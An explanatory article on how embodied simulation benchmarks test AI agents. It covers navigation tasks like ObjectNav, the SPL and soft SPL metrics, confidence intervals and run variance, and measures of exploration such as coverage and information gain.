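# Measuring the progress of agentic intelligence with embodied simulation benchmarks

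## What is an embodied simulation benchmark, and what does an agent do in one?

An embodied simulation benchmark is a test in which an AI system, called an embodied agent, controls a body inside a computer model of a place. The agent receives only the readings from the body's sensors. It acts, receives new readings, and repeats this cycle until the attempt ends. A program then checks whether the agent reached its goal. The body can be as simple as a cylinder with a camera or as complex as a humanoid robot. Early benchmarks mostly asked agents to find their way through unfamiliar buildings. Newer ones include household chores, assembly work and a soccer match.

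Researchers use simulation largely for practical reasons. Real robots learn no faster than real time, and a badly trained one can damage itself or its surroundings. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) adds that robots and rooms are expensive, rare situations are difficult to stage, and another laboratory's experiments are difficult to repeat. The Habitat simulator produced several thousand camera images per second on a single processor thread. Such speed changes which experiments are worth trying. With the 100-fold speed-up given in *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a six-month cycle of experiments takes under two days. Simulation also lets an experimenter move one chair and leave everything else exactly as it was.

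Roboticists have long joked that simulations are "doomed to succeed". In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) quote the joke and accept its point, but still recommend simulators because they make experiments reproducible. Whether success in simulation carries over to a real robot is a separate question.

### The parts of a benchmark

Two benchmarks whose tasks share a name can still differ in a dozen settings. This was already a problem by 2020, when *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) documented the details of one benchmark, the object-search track of that year's Habitat Challenge competition. The table gives those settings, plus the step limit that *Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022) reports for the same competition.

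| Part | What it is | Habitat Challenge, object search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Software that moves the body and computes what its sensors register | Habitat |
| Scenes | The places the agent can be in | 90 scanned indoor spaces, about 15 rooms each |
| Body | Shape and size, which decide where the agent fits | Modelled on the LoCoBot robot: 0.18 m in radius, 0.88 m tall |
| Sensors | Everything the agent can learn from | Color camera, depth camera (0.5 to 6 m), position and heading relative to the start |
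| Action set | Everything the agent can do | Forward 0.25 m; turn left or right 30°; look up or down 30°; stop |
| Task | The goal | Find any object of a named kind, out of 21 kinds |
| Step limit | When time runs out | 500 actions |
| Success rule | What counts as reaching the goal | Stop within about 1 m of such an object, at a spot from which it is visible |

The scenes in the table are three-dimensional scans of real homes, offices and churches. Batra and colleagues preferred scans because they wanted rooms with realistic sizes, layouts and furniture. In AI2-THOR, another simulator, artists design the rooms and a program can rearrange the objects. Other benchmarks generate rooms automatically from a random seed, which gives an endless supply and exact control but less realism. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreates 15 outdoor areas of a university campus from more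 than 50,000 video frames.

### One episode, from "find a chair" to the stop command

An episode is one attempt at one task. In the Habitat Challenge, a scene, a starting position and heading, and a goal define an episode. Anderson and colleagues sorted navigation goals into types, and two of these became standard tasks. In PointNav, the agent must go to given coordinates in an unfamiliar building, for example 5 m north and 3 m west of where it starts. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rules, which require the agent to declare itself done within 0.2 m of the target and within 500 steps. In ObjectNav, the agent must find any object of a named kind. The list of kinds varies, and *Uni-NaVid* (2024) describes a common later version that has only couch, bed, chair, toilet, plant and TV.

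PointNav is a geometry problem. An agent with a position sensor receives the distance and direction to the goal at every step, so it only needs to get around obstacles and remember where it has been. An ObjectNav agent isn't given the goal's location, so it has to search for the object and recognize it when it appears. It should preferably search in sensible places; Luo and colleagues point out that an agent shouldn't look for a refrigerator in the bathroom.

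Suppose the goal is "chair", under the rules in the table. The agent starts in a hallway with no map. Its camera shows a wall and the edge of a doorway, and its position sensor reads zero because the starting point is the origin. It turns left twice, 30° each time, to center the doorway in the picture. Twelve forward moves take it 3 m, into a kitchen. It sees a counter and a sink but no chair, so it turns around, goes back and tries the next room. There it sees the back of a chair behind a table. It walks around the table until it is less than a meter from the chair, then issues the stop command. The program checks the agent's position only after this command. Any chair counts, and in this competition the agent doesn't have to face it, as long as it could see the chair by turning on the spot. If the agent had never issued the command, the episode would have counted as a failure, even with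 the chair right in front of the camera.

Anderson and colleagues insisted on that last rule because without it an agent could stumble on the goal by wandering, and the test would not show whether it had recognized that it had arrived. The rule is also the hard part of the task. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed two agents through the same episode, with the goal "flower vase". Their own agent came within 0.25 m of the vase at step 59 and stopped at step 60. The other, LightNav-0, got there sooner, at step 40, with the vase in view, but then turned away and stopped at step 280, 7.4 m from the vase. Across tests with unfamiliar kinds of goal, one trained agent came within 0.25 m of a goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. The same agent succeeded in 89% when Liu and colleagues told it at each step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was.

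An agent also fails if it stops too early. Luo and colleagues show an agent that was looking for a bed but stopped when it saw a sofa from an odd angle. An agent that needs 100 steps to reach its goal has 99 earlier chances to make that mistake. If it judged each image correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would avoid stopping early only about 37% of the time.

Researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds. They often report it with SPL, a score that also accounts for how direct the agent's route was.

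### Acting when most of the world is hidden

The agent never saw the whole apartment during the chair episode. This condition is called partial observability, and its standard mathematical form is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought it from operations research to AI in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

The world has a state, which here means the layout of the apartment and the positions of the agent and every object. The agent cannot observe this state directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state, such as a camera image. The agent's history is the list of all its observations and actions so far. Its policy, the rule for choosing its next action, can use only the goal and the history. *SpatialWorld* (Gao,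 Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines its 760 tasks in this way and limits each observation to one color image, with no depth reading or map.

Ideally, an agent turns its history into a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. Suppose an apartment has one chair, in either the kitchen or the study, and the agent starts by giving each room a probability of 0.5. It looks into the kitchen from the doorway and sees no chair. A table blocks part of the view, so the agent would miss a chair in the kitchen 20% of the time. If the chair is in the study, the agent is certain to see none in the kitchen.

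- Chair in the kitchen, but out of sight: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- Chair in the study: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.6, gives the new belief, about 0.17 for the kitchen and 0.83 for the study. If a second look from another angle, with the same 20% chance of a miss, also found nothing, the kitchen's probability would fall to about 0.04.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the general rule. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

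b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

b(s) is the old probability of state *s*, T is the chance that the action turns *s* into *s′*, and O is the chance of getting that observation in *s′*. The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the apartment, T had no effect on the result because looking doesn't move the chairs.

T matters once the agent is unsure of its position. In an example from the same paper, a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot would recognize; the other three look identical, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. It tries again and still sees no goal, and its belief for square 4 rises to 0.74. The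 two observations alone don't distinguish these three squares, but a move east from square 2 would probably have reached the goal, so the robot is most likely in square 4, against the east wall.

The framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because most do both. Whether the agent should check behind the kitchen table before it leaves depends on how many steps the check takes and how far away the study is.

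Real apartments have too many possible states to list, and an agent does not need to store probabilities. According to Luo and colleagues, the winner of the 2020 Habitat object-search competition built an explicit map, while the 2021 winner relied on a neural network's internal memory. The belief is better thought of as a standard for what an agent with perfect memory and reasoning would know.

### Why questions about pictures are a different test

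Many tests of spatial reasoning show a model some images or a video and ask, say, which of two objects is closer. Zheng and colleagues call the model in such a test a "passive observer". It can't act or choose where the camera points, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. By contrast, an embodied agent that takes a wrong turn at step 10 gets all its later images from the wrong room. It also has to decide when it has seen enough.

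*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) compared how well models answered questions about the layout of generated rooms when they explored the rooms themselves and when they received a ready-made record of an exploration. GPT-5.2 scored 57% with the record and 46% when it explored for itself, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 60.5% to 57.3%. Because the drop differed so much between the two models, a score on fixed images is a poor guide to how well a model will do when it has to choose its own views.

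### From joint commands to "pick up the cup"

An action can be as low-level as a command to a single joint or as high-level as "pick up the cup", and the level the designers choose determines which part of the job they are testing. ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions, uses high-level actions. According to Deitke and colleagues, its Pickup action succeeds whenever the agent is looking at the object and is close enough. A good score on ALFRED is therefore evidence that the agent can put steps in the right order, but not that it can physically grasp objects.

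ObjectNav's short moves are a deliberate compromise. Batra and colleagues ruled out actions like "teleport to kitchen" because they would remove the search problem, and left out motor control because it is a different problem that would overshadow the search. *VABench* (2026) uses lower-level actions, requiring models to specify a robot arm's motions in metric units. At the lowest level, the agent commands every joint and has to work out even how to walk.

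A model's performance can vary greatly with the level of action it has to choose. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) has 1,128 tasks in four environments. The models of early 2025 did well on its high-level household tasks but badly on low-level manipulation, where the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%. The tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the level of action.

### Three kinds of agent

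In the first years, nearly every agent was a trained policy, a neural network trained on the benchmark's own task in buildings not used for testing. Savva and colleagues trained PointNav agents for 75 million steps, compared with five million in earlier work, and found that at this scale they outperformed classical programs that build a map as they go. Other policies learn by imitating demonstrations. Liu and colleagues used 3.1 million demonstrations from a program that explores by heading for the edge of the known area. Most recent policies of this sort start as vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and are then trained further on navigation.

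A vision-language model can also take the test zero-shot, without any training on the task. The benchmark's software sends it the current image and a list of allowed actions, and the model replies with its choice. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the choices include Move, Rotate, Pick, Place and EndTask. Zheng and colleagues let the model name several short moves in one reply to save time, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about three moves per reply.

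The newest kind of agent is the coding agent, a language model that acts by writing and running programs inside software (the harness) that gives it tools and memory. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,156 tasks for coding agents on 47 simulated robots. Each task includes a written instruction, a fixed starting scene, limits on time and computing power, and a verifier, which is a grading program that the agent cannot alter. In the Standard setting, the agent gets information only from the robot's sensors and usually cannot start over, but the simulation pauses while the agent computes its next action. In the Realtime setting, the simulation keeps running. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the simulator's full state and reset it without limit.

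A coding agent also chooses how to control the robot. It can send commands in batches and check the result of each (direct control), write a program to control the robot, or train a policy and hand control to it. Another AI model sorted 1,489 attempts by approach. Agents used direct control in 61% of attempts in the Standard setting, but wrote a program in 97% of those in the Realtime setting, where there is no time to stop and think. They trained a policy in only six attempts in the sample. The exception was the soccer match, where the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. When Wang and colleagues supplied a graphics processor and a training library, agents trained a policy in 10 of 12 Standard attempts and won three of those 10. Without that equipment, agents wrote their walking routines by hand and never won in the Standard or Realtime setting.

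## How is an agent's attempt turned into a score, and how precise is the score?

An agent's success rate depends heavily on how close it must get to the goal. The usual limit is 0.2 m in PointNav and about 1 m in ObjectNav. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for agents that follow directions in words. Success rates measured under different limits are not comparable.

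The score also depends on how the program measures distance. Anderson and colleagues recommended measuring the shortest walkable route, because an agent can be half a meter from its goal in a straight line and still have a wall in between. Batra and colleagues used straight-line distance for ObjectNav but also required the object to be visible from the stopping point, which rules out most such cases.

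The success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight to the chair from one that tours the whole building first. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed SPL, success weighted by path length, as the primary measure of navigation:

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode *i*, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent walked. The maximum in the formula caps the credit for an episode at 1. Without it, an agent that stopped slightly short of the goal, but close enough to succeed, could earn more than full credit.

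Suppose the shortest route is 8 m in each of three episodes. The agent reaches the goal after 10 m in the first and after 16 m in the second, and it fails in the third. The episodes earn 8/10 = 0.8, 8/16 = 0.5 and 0. The success rate is 67%, and the success weighted by path length (SPL), which is the average of the three episode scores, is 1.3/3, or 0.43.

Very different agents can have the same SPL. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, an agent that takes the shortest possible route in half of its episodes and fails in the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. Researchers usually report SPL next to the success rate for this reason, and the two measures can rank agents differently. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ObjectNav agents in the scanned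 buildings of the Matterport3D collection. ASCENT succeeded in 44.5% of episodes and VLFM in 36.4%, but VLFM had the higher SPL, 0.175 against 0.155.

### What SPL hides

SPL gives no credit for a near miss. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that crosses 30 m of a building and stops just outside the limit gets the same 0 as an agent that never moves. This also makes SPL noisy. Suppose an agent takes nearly the same route in every episode, but wheel slip makes it stop just inside the limit half the time and just outside it the other half. It might score 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, although its behavior hardly varies. Batra and colleagues observed high variance in practice, especially with noisy movement, which means researchers have to run many more episodes.

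SPL counts only distance, so turning on the spot and pausing don't lower an agent's score. An agent can look all the way around at every doorway without penalty, and SPL doesn't measure how much each look reduces the agent's uncertainty (the information gain). *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest route often isn't the fastest, because a real robot loses time in tight turns, and proposes scoring time instead of distance.

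Scores from different sets of episodes aren't comparable if the routes differ much in length. A 2 m detour cuts the credit to 0.67 on a 4 m route but only to 0.91 on a 20 m route.

A more basic problem arises when the agent has to search for the goal, because it can then match the shortest route only by luck. The score doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor searching and how much from not knowing the building. In ObjectNav, the shortest route leads to the nearest object of the right kind, so an agent that starts near one chair but finds a distant one succeeds with a low score.

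Liu and colleagues therefore report a version of SPL that replaces the shortest route with the path taken by their exploration program, which heads for the edge of the known area. If that program had walked 20 m in the episodes above, the agent's 10 m and 16 m successes would both earn full credit. This version is fairer to an agent that has to search, but it gives the same score to two successful agents if both take shorter paths than the program.

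The highest achievable SPL can be well below 1 even when the agent knows where the goal is. The 2020 and 2021 Habitat PointNav competitions added noise to the robot's movement and sensors. Deitke and colleagues put the maximum SPL in those competitions at 0.76 for an agent that knew its exact position, so a score of 0.74 was close to the best possible.

In some worlds, the path lengths are estimates. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses SPL for 180 Minecraft tasks, many of them in places with no floor plan. It derives the reference route from a simplified model of how a player can move. It measures the agent's path from position readings taken about once a second, which can miss small detours and make the path look shorter than it was.

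### Credit for part of a task

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, proposed soft SPL, which replaces the verdict of success or failure with the agent's progress toward the goal:

Soft SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ ÷ Dᵢ) × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Dᵢ is the walking distance to the goal at the start of the episode, and dᵢ is that distance at the end. Suppose the agent in the earlier example walked 7 m along the shortest route in its failed episode and stopped 1 m short of the goal, and that its two successful episodes ended exactly at the goal.

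| Episode | Walked | Distance left | Success | SPL | Soft SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 0 m | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 m | 0 m | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7 m | 1 m | No | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average | 11 m | 0.33 m | 67% | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The failure scores higher than either success under soft SPL, which does not depend on whether the agent recognized that it had arrived. The agents in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) have no position sensor, so they can follow a sensible route and still stop in the wrong place because they have lost track of where they are. The paper therefore treats SPL mainly as a measure of how well an agent keeps track of its position, and soft SPL as a measure of how well it chooses its route.

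Soft SPL is harder to interpret in ObjectNav. An agent can end up closer to a chair by chance without ever having seen one. An agent that sensibly checks the kitchen first may end up farther from the chair than it started, which makes its progress negative.

A simpler option is to report distances directly. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) gives the reduction in distance to the goal and the path length alongside SPL. Another common measure, the oracle success rate, counts an episode as a success if the agent was ever within the limit, even if it then walked on. The gap between this rate and the ordinary success rate shows how often the agent reached the goal but did not stop there. This gap was 24 points for the agent that Liu and colleagues tested on unfamiliar kinds of goal.

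Tasks with several parts allow partial credit. In the MultiON competition, an agent has to find a series of objects in order. MultiON Challenge's *Evaluation Details* defines Progress as the share of these objects that the agent finds. One wrong "found" command ends the episode, so an agent that makes this mistake on the first object gets a Progress score of zero.

Partial credit can substantially raise a score. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test with ten household and industrial tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes but scored 71.0 out of 100, because the other 39 episodes earned about 26 points each on average. Each benchmark's designers decide how much credit to give for partial completion, so equal scores on two benchmarks don't necessarily mean the same thing.

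Wang and colleagues scored their Embodied First Exam by success rate alone and described partial progress separately. They divided 427 tasks into 2,411 stages, each a change in the world that the task requires. To put a tomato into a closed fridge, for example, the robot must open the fridge, put the tomato inside and close the fridge. A stage graph records which stages must come before others. All eight agents failed a task that involved packing a lunch box, but the stages show that the three strongest each packed three or four foods, while four of the others packed none. AI models wrote the graphs and judged from recordings which stages each attempt had completed, so these labels are less certain than the grading program's result.

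### Reliability and validity

A score's reliability is the degree to which a rerun would reproduce it, and its validity is the degree to which it reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Running more episodes improves reliability but not validity.

Two agents can have the same success rate on ObjectNav but fail for different reasons, so the score's validity needs its own evidence. Luo and colleagues compared their agent, Stubborn, with the winner of the 2021 Habitat object-search competition, and both had a success rate of 23.7%. About 15% of the winner's failures came from circling the same places, compared with 1% of Stubborn's. In 16% of Stubborn's failures, the object was on another floor, compared with under 1% of the winner's.

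Both agents failed most often because they mistook another object for the goal. When the simulator gave the winning agent correct object labels, its success rate rose from 23.7% to an estimated 40%. The original score therefore depended to a large extent on how well the agent recognized objects, as well as on how well it explored.

### How large is the sampling error?

A benchmark tests an agent on a limited number of episodes, so luck plays a part in the score. If the episodes are independent, a success rate *p* over *n* episodes has a 95% margin of error of roughly

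± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-6 Astra solved 153 of 456 tests in the main setting of the Embodied First Exam, or 34%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. The humanoid test had 61 successes in 100 episodes, or 61%, plus or minus 10 points. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true success rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

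The formula works poorly when there are few episodes and the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. In an example from NVIDIA, which uses an exact method, a 90% success rate over 70 attempts gives a range of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

A comparison between two agents can be more precise if both attempt the same episodes, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Lan and colleagues tested their ObjectNav agent on the same 2,000 episodes with and without one of its parts. Switching it off lowered the success rate by 3.40 points, with a 95% range of 1.70 to 5.05, or about 1.7 points either way. If each version had attempted a separate set of 2,000 episodes, that margin would have been about 2.9 points.

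### Episodes that share a task or a building

The margins above assume that episodes are independent. In practice they rarely are, which makes the margins too small. The humanoid test had ten episodes for each of its ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and never got any laundry into the washing machine. Ten more laundry episodes would have added very little information. For estimating how well the model would do on other household and industrial tasks, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 100. Treating the ten task results as the sample gives a margin of more than 20 points either way, about twice the earlier figure.

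Buildings cause the same problem. If a building has narrow doorways or a bad scan, all of its episodes become harder together. A standard correction estimates how many independent episodes the sample is worth:

Effective number of episodes = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*m* is the number of episodes per building, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two episodes in the same building. Luo and colleagues used 2,000 validation episodes from Matterport3D, whose standard validation set has 11 buildings, or about 180 episodes per building. If ρ were only 0.05, those 2,000 episodes would give about as precise an estimate as 200 independent ones. At a success rate of 24%, the margin would grow from about 2 points to 6. It would shrink with more buildings, but barely with more episodes in the same 11.

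### Would a second run give the same score?

The same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and some simulators don't produce exactly the same motion each time they receive the same commands. Wang and colleagues found this simulator variation in four groups of tasks. In the Privileged setting, their grading program replays the robot's recorded actions for those tasks up to three times and accepts the attempt if any replay succeeds. A sequence of actions that works half the time would therefore pass 87.5% of the time.

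Each agent in the Embodied First Exam made only one attempt per test, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated runs and confidence intervals for future work. GPT-6 Astra did have something close to a rerun, in which the only change was that the software no longer told it when it had succeeded. On the 391 tasks compared, it scored 31%, against 28% the first time. But it solved 19% of its earlier failures at stages that need precision and 14% of those at coarser stages, so many individual results changed even though the overall score was fairly stable. Showing that one agent can do a particular task and another can't therefore takes more than one attempt by each.

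The most direct measurements of how much scores vary between runs come from agents that work on software rather than control a body. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation, based on such repeated runs, that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

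Reruns don't always vary this much. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got an identical score every time on 48 of them. It fully solved 42 of the tasks (84%) in every run, but because 50 tasks is a small sample, this figure has a margin of error of about 10 points as an estimate of the model's success on similar tasks.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns against confusing these two kinds of uncertainty in robot tests. It runs each robot policy three times on the same tasks, using a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) each time. The spread between the three scores reflects randomness in the simulator and the policy. It doesn't measure how the score would change with different tasks, so it isn't a confidence interval for the policy's general ability.

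Training adds another source of variation, because retraining the same network with a new seed produces a different policy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an experiment that fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. Testing a single trained policy a thousand times gives a precise score for that policy, but showing that one training method is better than another requires training several policies with each.

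## Can a benchmark measure how well an agent explores?

A success rate is a poor measure of exploration, because success also depends on where the target is and whether the agent recognizes it. In the earlier search for a chair, the agent would have succeeded much sooner if the chair had been in the kitchen, although its search would have been no better. Luck of this kind averages out over many episodes, but recognition errors don't, and they caused many failures for the winner of the 2021 Habitat object search.

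Knowledge of typical homes helps too. An agent that looks for the toilet in the bathroom will find it quickly, which is the right approach in a real home, but it may search badly without such a clue. Designers can remove the clue by placing objects at random. In *TongSIM*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) scattered paper balls across the floors of furnished interiors with several rooms, and the agent had to collect every ball within a step limit. People always succeeded, while a trained policy succeeded in 60% of episodes. In the failed episodes, the policy often got stuck among obstacles and had difficulty crossing from one room to another, so the 60% reflects steering as well as exploration.

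### How much of the building did the agent see?

A more direct measure is coverage, the share of a building that the agent has seen. *GLEAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to map indoor spaces, and it covered about 84% of a scanned building outside its training data. Measuring coverage does not require a target for the agent to find, but the score depends on what counts as seen.

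La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) measured exploration in two ways in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*. Room coverage is the share of rooms the agent enters. Object coverage is the share of objects it sees clearly, which requires an object to fill at least 200 pixels of an image. They tested eleven vision-language models over 5,552 episodes in 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools. In each episode, an evacuation alarm sounds, and the agent has to explore an unfamiliar building, record what it sees and name the safest room for people to gather in. It can take up to ten steps per room in the building.

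Each model used one or both of two memory setups. In the first, a program stores the agent's map and shows it to the model at every step. In the second, the model has only the history of its images and replies. An early stop means the agent chose to finish with rooms unvisited and steps left. The table gives percentages under normal conditions, first with the stored map and then without it.

| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Early stops |
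|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 / 100 | 80 / 81 | 6 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 / 95 | 57 / 78 | 74 / 21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 / 93 | 59 / 76 | 74 / 10 |
| Open-weight models, average | 52 / 57 | 39 / 42 | 51 / 48 |

Gemini 4 Argon entered nearly every room but still missed a fifth of the objects, so room coverage alone would have made its exploration look almost perfect. The rate of early stops also helps distinguish stopping too soon from running out of steps with much of the home unexplored. With the stored map, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL 235B stopped early in 96% of its episodes. Mistral Small 24B did so in only 1%, but had entered an average of 41% of the rooms when it ran out of steps.

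Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol explored much less when a program kept the map for them, so coverage depends on both the model and its harness. To limit costs, La Malfa and colleagues switched off reasoning for these two models and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so all three might explore better at their usual settings.

The agent's final decision was a poor guide to how well it had explored. In 75% of episodes with the stored map, the open-weight models chose a room that was not clearly worse than any other they had entered, compared with 64% for the three closed models. The open-weight models had entered fewer rooms, so they had fewer ways to choose badly. Choosing at random among the rooms entered would have scored 66% for the open-weight models and 49% for the closed ones.

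Coverage also doesn't show whether the agent learned where things are. *SpatialScout* (2026) requires the agent to give the 3D position of each object on a list, and scores how many objects it locates and how accurately. *SpatialScout-V2* (2026) applies this test to 100 real homes with 3,171 target objects. The seven agents tested often submitted positions for most of the objects, but the positions were imprecise.

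### How much could the agent have learned?

An agent can see an object and still be unsure where it is. *Theory of Space*, which Zhang and colleagues released in February 2026, measures this uncertainty. Its standard test uses 100 computer-generated layouts, each with three connected rooms and four objects per room. The agent knows the number of rooms and the names of all the objects, but not where anything is. It can turn, look, or go to an object in view, and it decides when to stop. It explores only to learn the layout well enough to answer questions later, not to find a target.

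Every layout exists in two versions. In the image version, the agent receives a picture from its current position. In the text version, it receives a description such as "chair, front-left, near", where "front-left" means 22.5° to 45° to the left and "near" means at most two grid squares away. Because the layouts are identical, a model that does well with text and badly with images probably has trouble reading the images.

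One description leaves several squares where the chair could be. A second description from another spot rules out some of them. After each observation, a program removes every position that conflicts with what the agent has received so far, and then calculates

Information gain = 1 − Σᵢ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ) ÷ (N × log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions each object could have at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of positions still possible for object *i*. The score is 0 if the agent has learned nothing and 1 if only one position remains for every object.

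Suppose there are two objects with 36 possible positions each. The agent's observations narrow the first object to one position and the second to six. Since log₂ 1 is 0, log₂ 6 is about 2.585 and log₂ 36 is about 5.17, the score is

1 − (0 + 2.585) ÷ (2 × 5.17) = 0.75

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal proportional reductions, so narrowing an object's possible positions from 36 to six earns as much as narrowing them from six to one. In the benchmark itself, each object starts with 400 possible positions on a 20-by-20 grid.

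The program draws these conclusions, not the model, so information gain measures what a perfect reasoner could work out from the agent's observations. It measures exploration alone, so an agent could score 1 and still get every question wrong. Zhang and colleagues use information gain mainly in the text version, where the descriptions are deliberately vague, and report coverage for the image version.

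In the text version, GPT-5.2 gathered information quickly at first but then slowed down and often stopped too soon. It finished with less information than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the exploration histories, GPT-5.2 tended to head for any door as soon as it saw one, often before it had finished looking around the room. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around before moving on.

### Answering from another explorer's record

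After exploring, the model answers nine kinds of question, 2,700 in total in each version. One kind asks for the direction and distance from one object to another, and a second asks what the agent would see from a given object's position. A wrong answer can mean the agent never looked in the right place or misunderstood what it saw.

To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues also had each model answer from the record of a scripted explorer, a program that follows fixed rules. In the image version, the program looks in all four directions, goes through a door, and repeats this until it has seen every room. The program for the text version also keeps a list of possible positions for each object. It picks the object with the most positions left and moves to a spot where another look should rule out many of them.

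The model and the questions stay the same, and only the source of the observations changes. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the model loses by exploring for itself. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Images, own exploration | Images, scripted record | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
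| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| People | 96.4 | not tested | 86.7 | not tested |

All three models did worse when they explored for themselves. They also took longer, averaging about 14 to 20 steps in the image version, compared with about nine for the scripted explorer. In the text version, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with the simpler explorer's record of about nine steps. It scored 83.9, well above the 72.0 from its own longer exploration, so the extra observations in a longer record don't explain the gap.

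The gap grew with the number of rooms. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 7.8 points lower when it explored for itself in two rooms and 12.3 points lower in four. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.5 points lower in two rooms and 4.7 lower in four.

Zhang and colleagues call active exploration the bottleneck. The text results support this for GPT-5.2, which scored higher than people once it had a good record. The image results don't, because GPT-5.2 scored 50 points below people and the scripted record recovered only 11 of those points. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recovered three of 39. Most of the shortfall with images therefore came from reading the pictures or reasoning about them. The human scores are rough, since three people each explored five scenes per version, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

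Two other details make the gap a less certain measure of exploration. Gemini's 3.2-point loss averages mixed results. When asked which object it was standing at, for example, Gemini scored 68.2 after its own exploration and 57.5 with the scripted record. The two conditions also differ in more than the choice of views, because a model that explores has to plan its moves while making sense of its observations. Giving each model a tidy record of its own exploration would separate the effect of the views it chose from the effect of doing both tasks at once.

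### Views from one spot, a random route and a planned route

*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) found that models did much better when they explored than when they viewed images passively, which seems at first to contradict these results. The benchmark has 3,081 tasks of 29 kinds in simulated buildings. The agent can take up to 30 steps and can handle objects as well as move around. For example, it might look at a glass from above, walk around it, pick it up or pour it out to find out whether a chestnut is inside the glass or behind it.

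Each model answered the questions under four conditions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with each kind of task counting equally.

| Views the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One view from the starting point | 38 | 40 |
| 30 views along a random route | 38 | 39 |
| Views it chose by exploring | 50 | 52 |
| Views along a planned route | 70 | 71 |

The two papers seem to contradict each other because they use the word "passive" differently. In *Theory of Space*, the passive model receives a scripted record of competent exploration. In *ESI-Bench*, it receives one view or a random set, and the closest equivalent to that record is the planned route. Both benchmarks show that models do worse with views they choose themselves than with well-chosen ones. *ESI-Bench* also shows that models do much better with their own views than with random ones.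 Thirty random views were no more useful than one, so the benefit of exploring came from choosing the views, not from having more of them.

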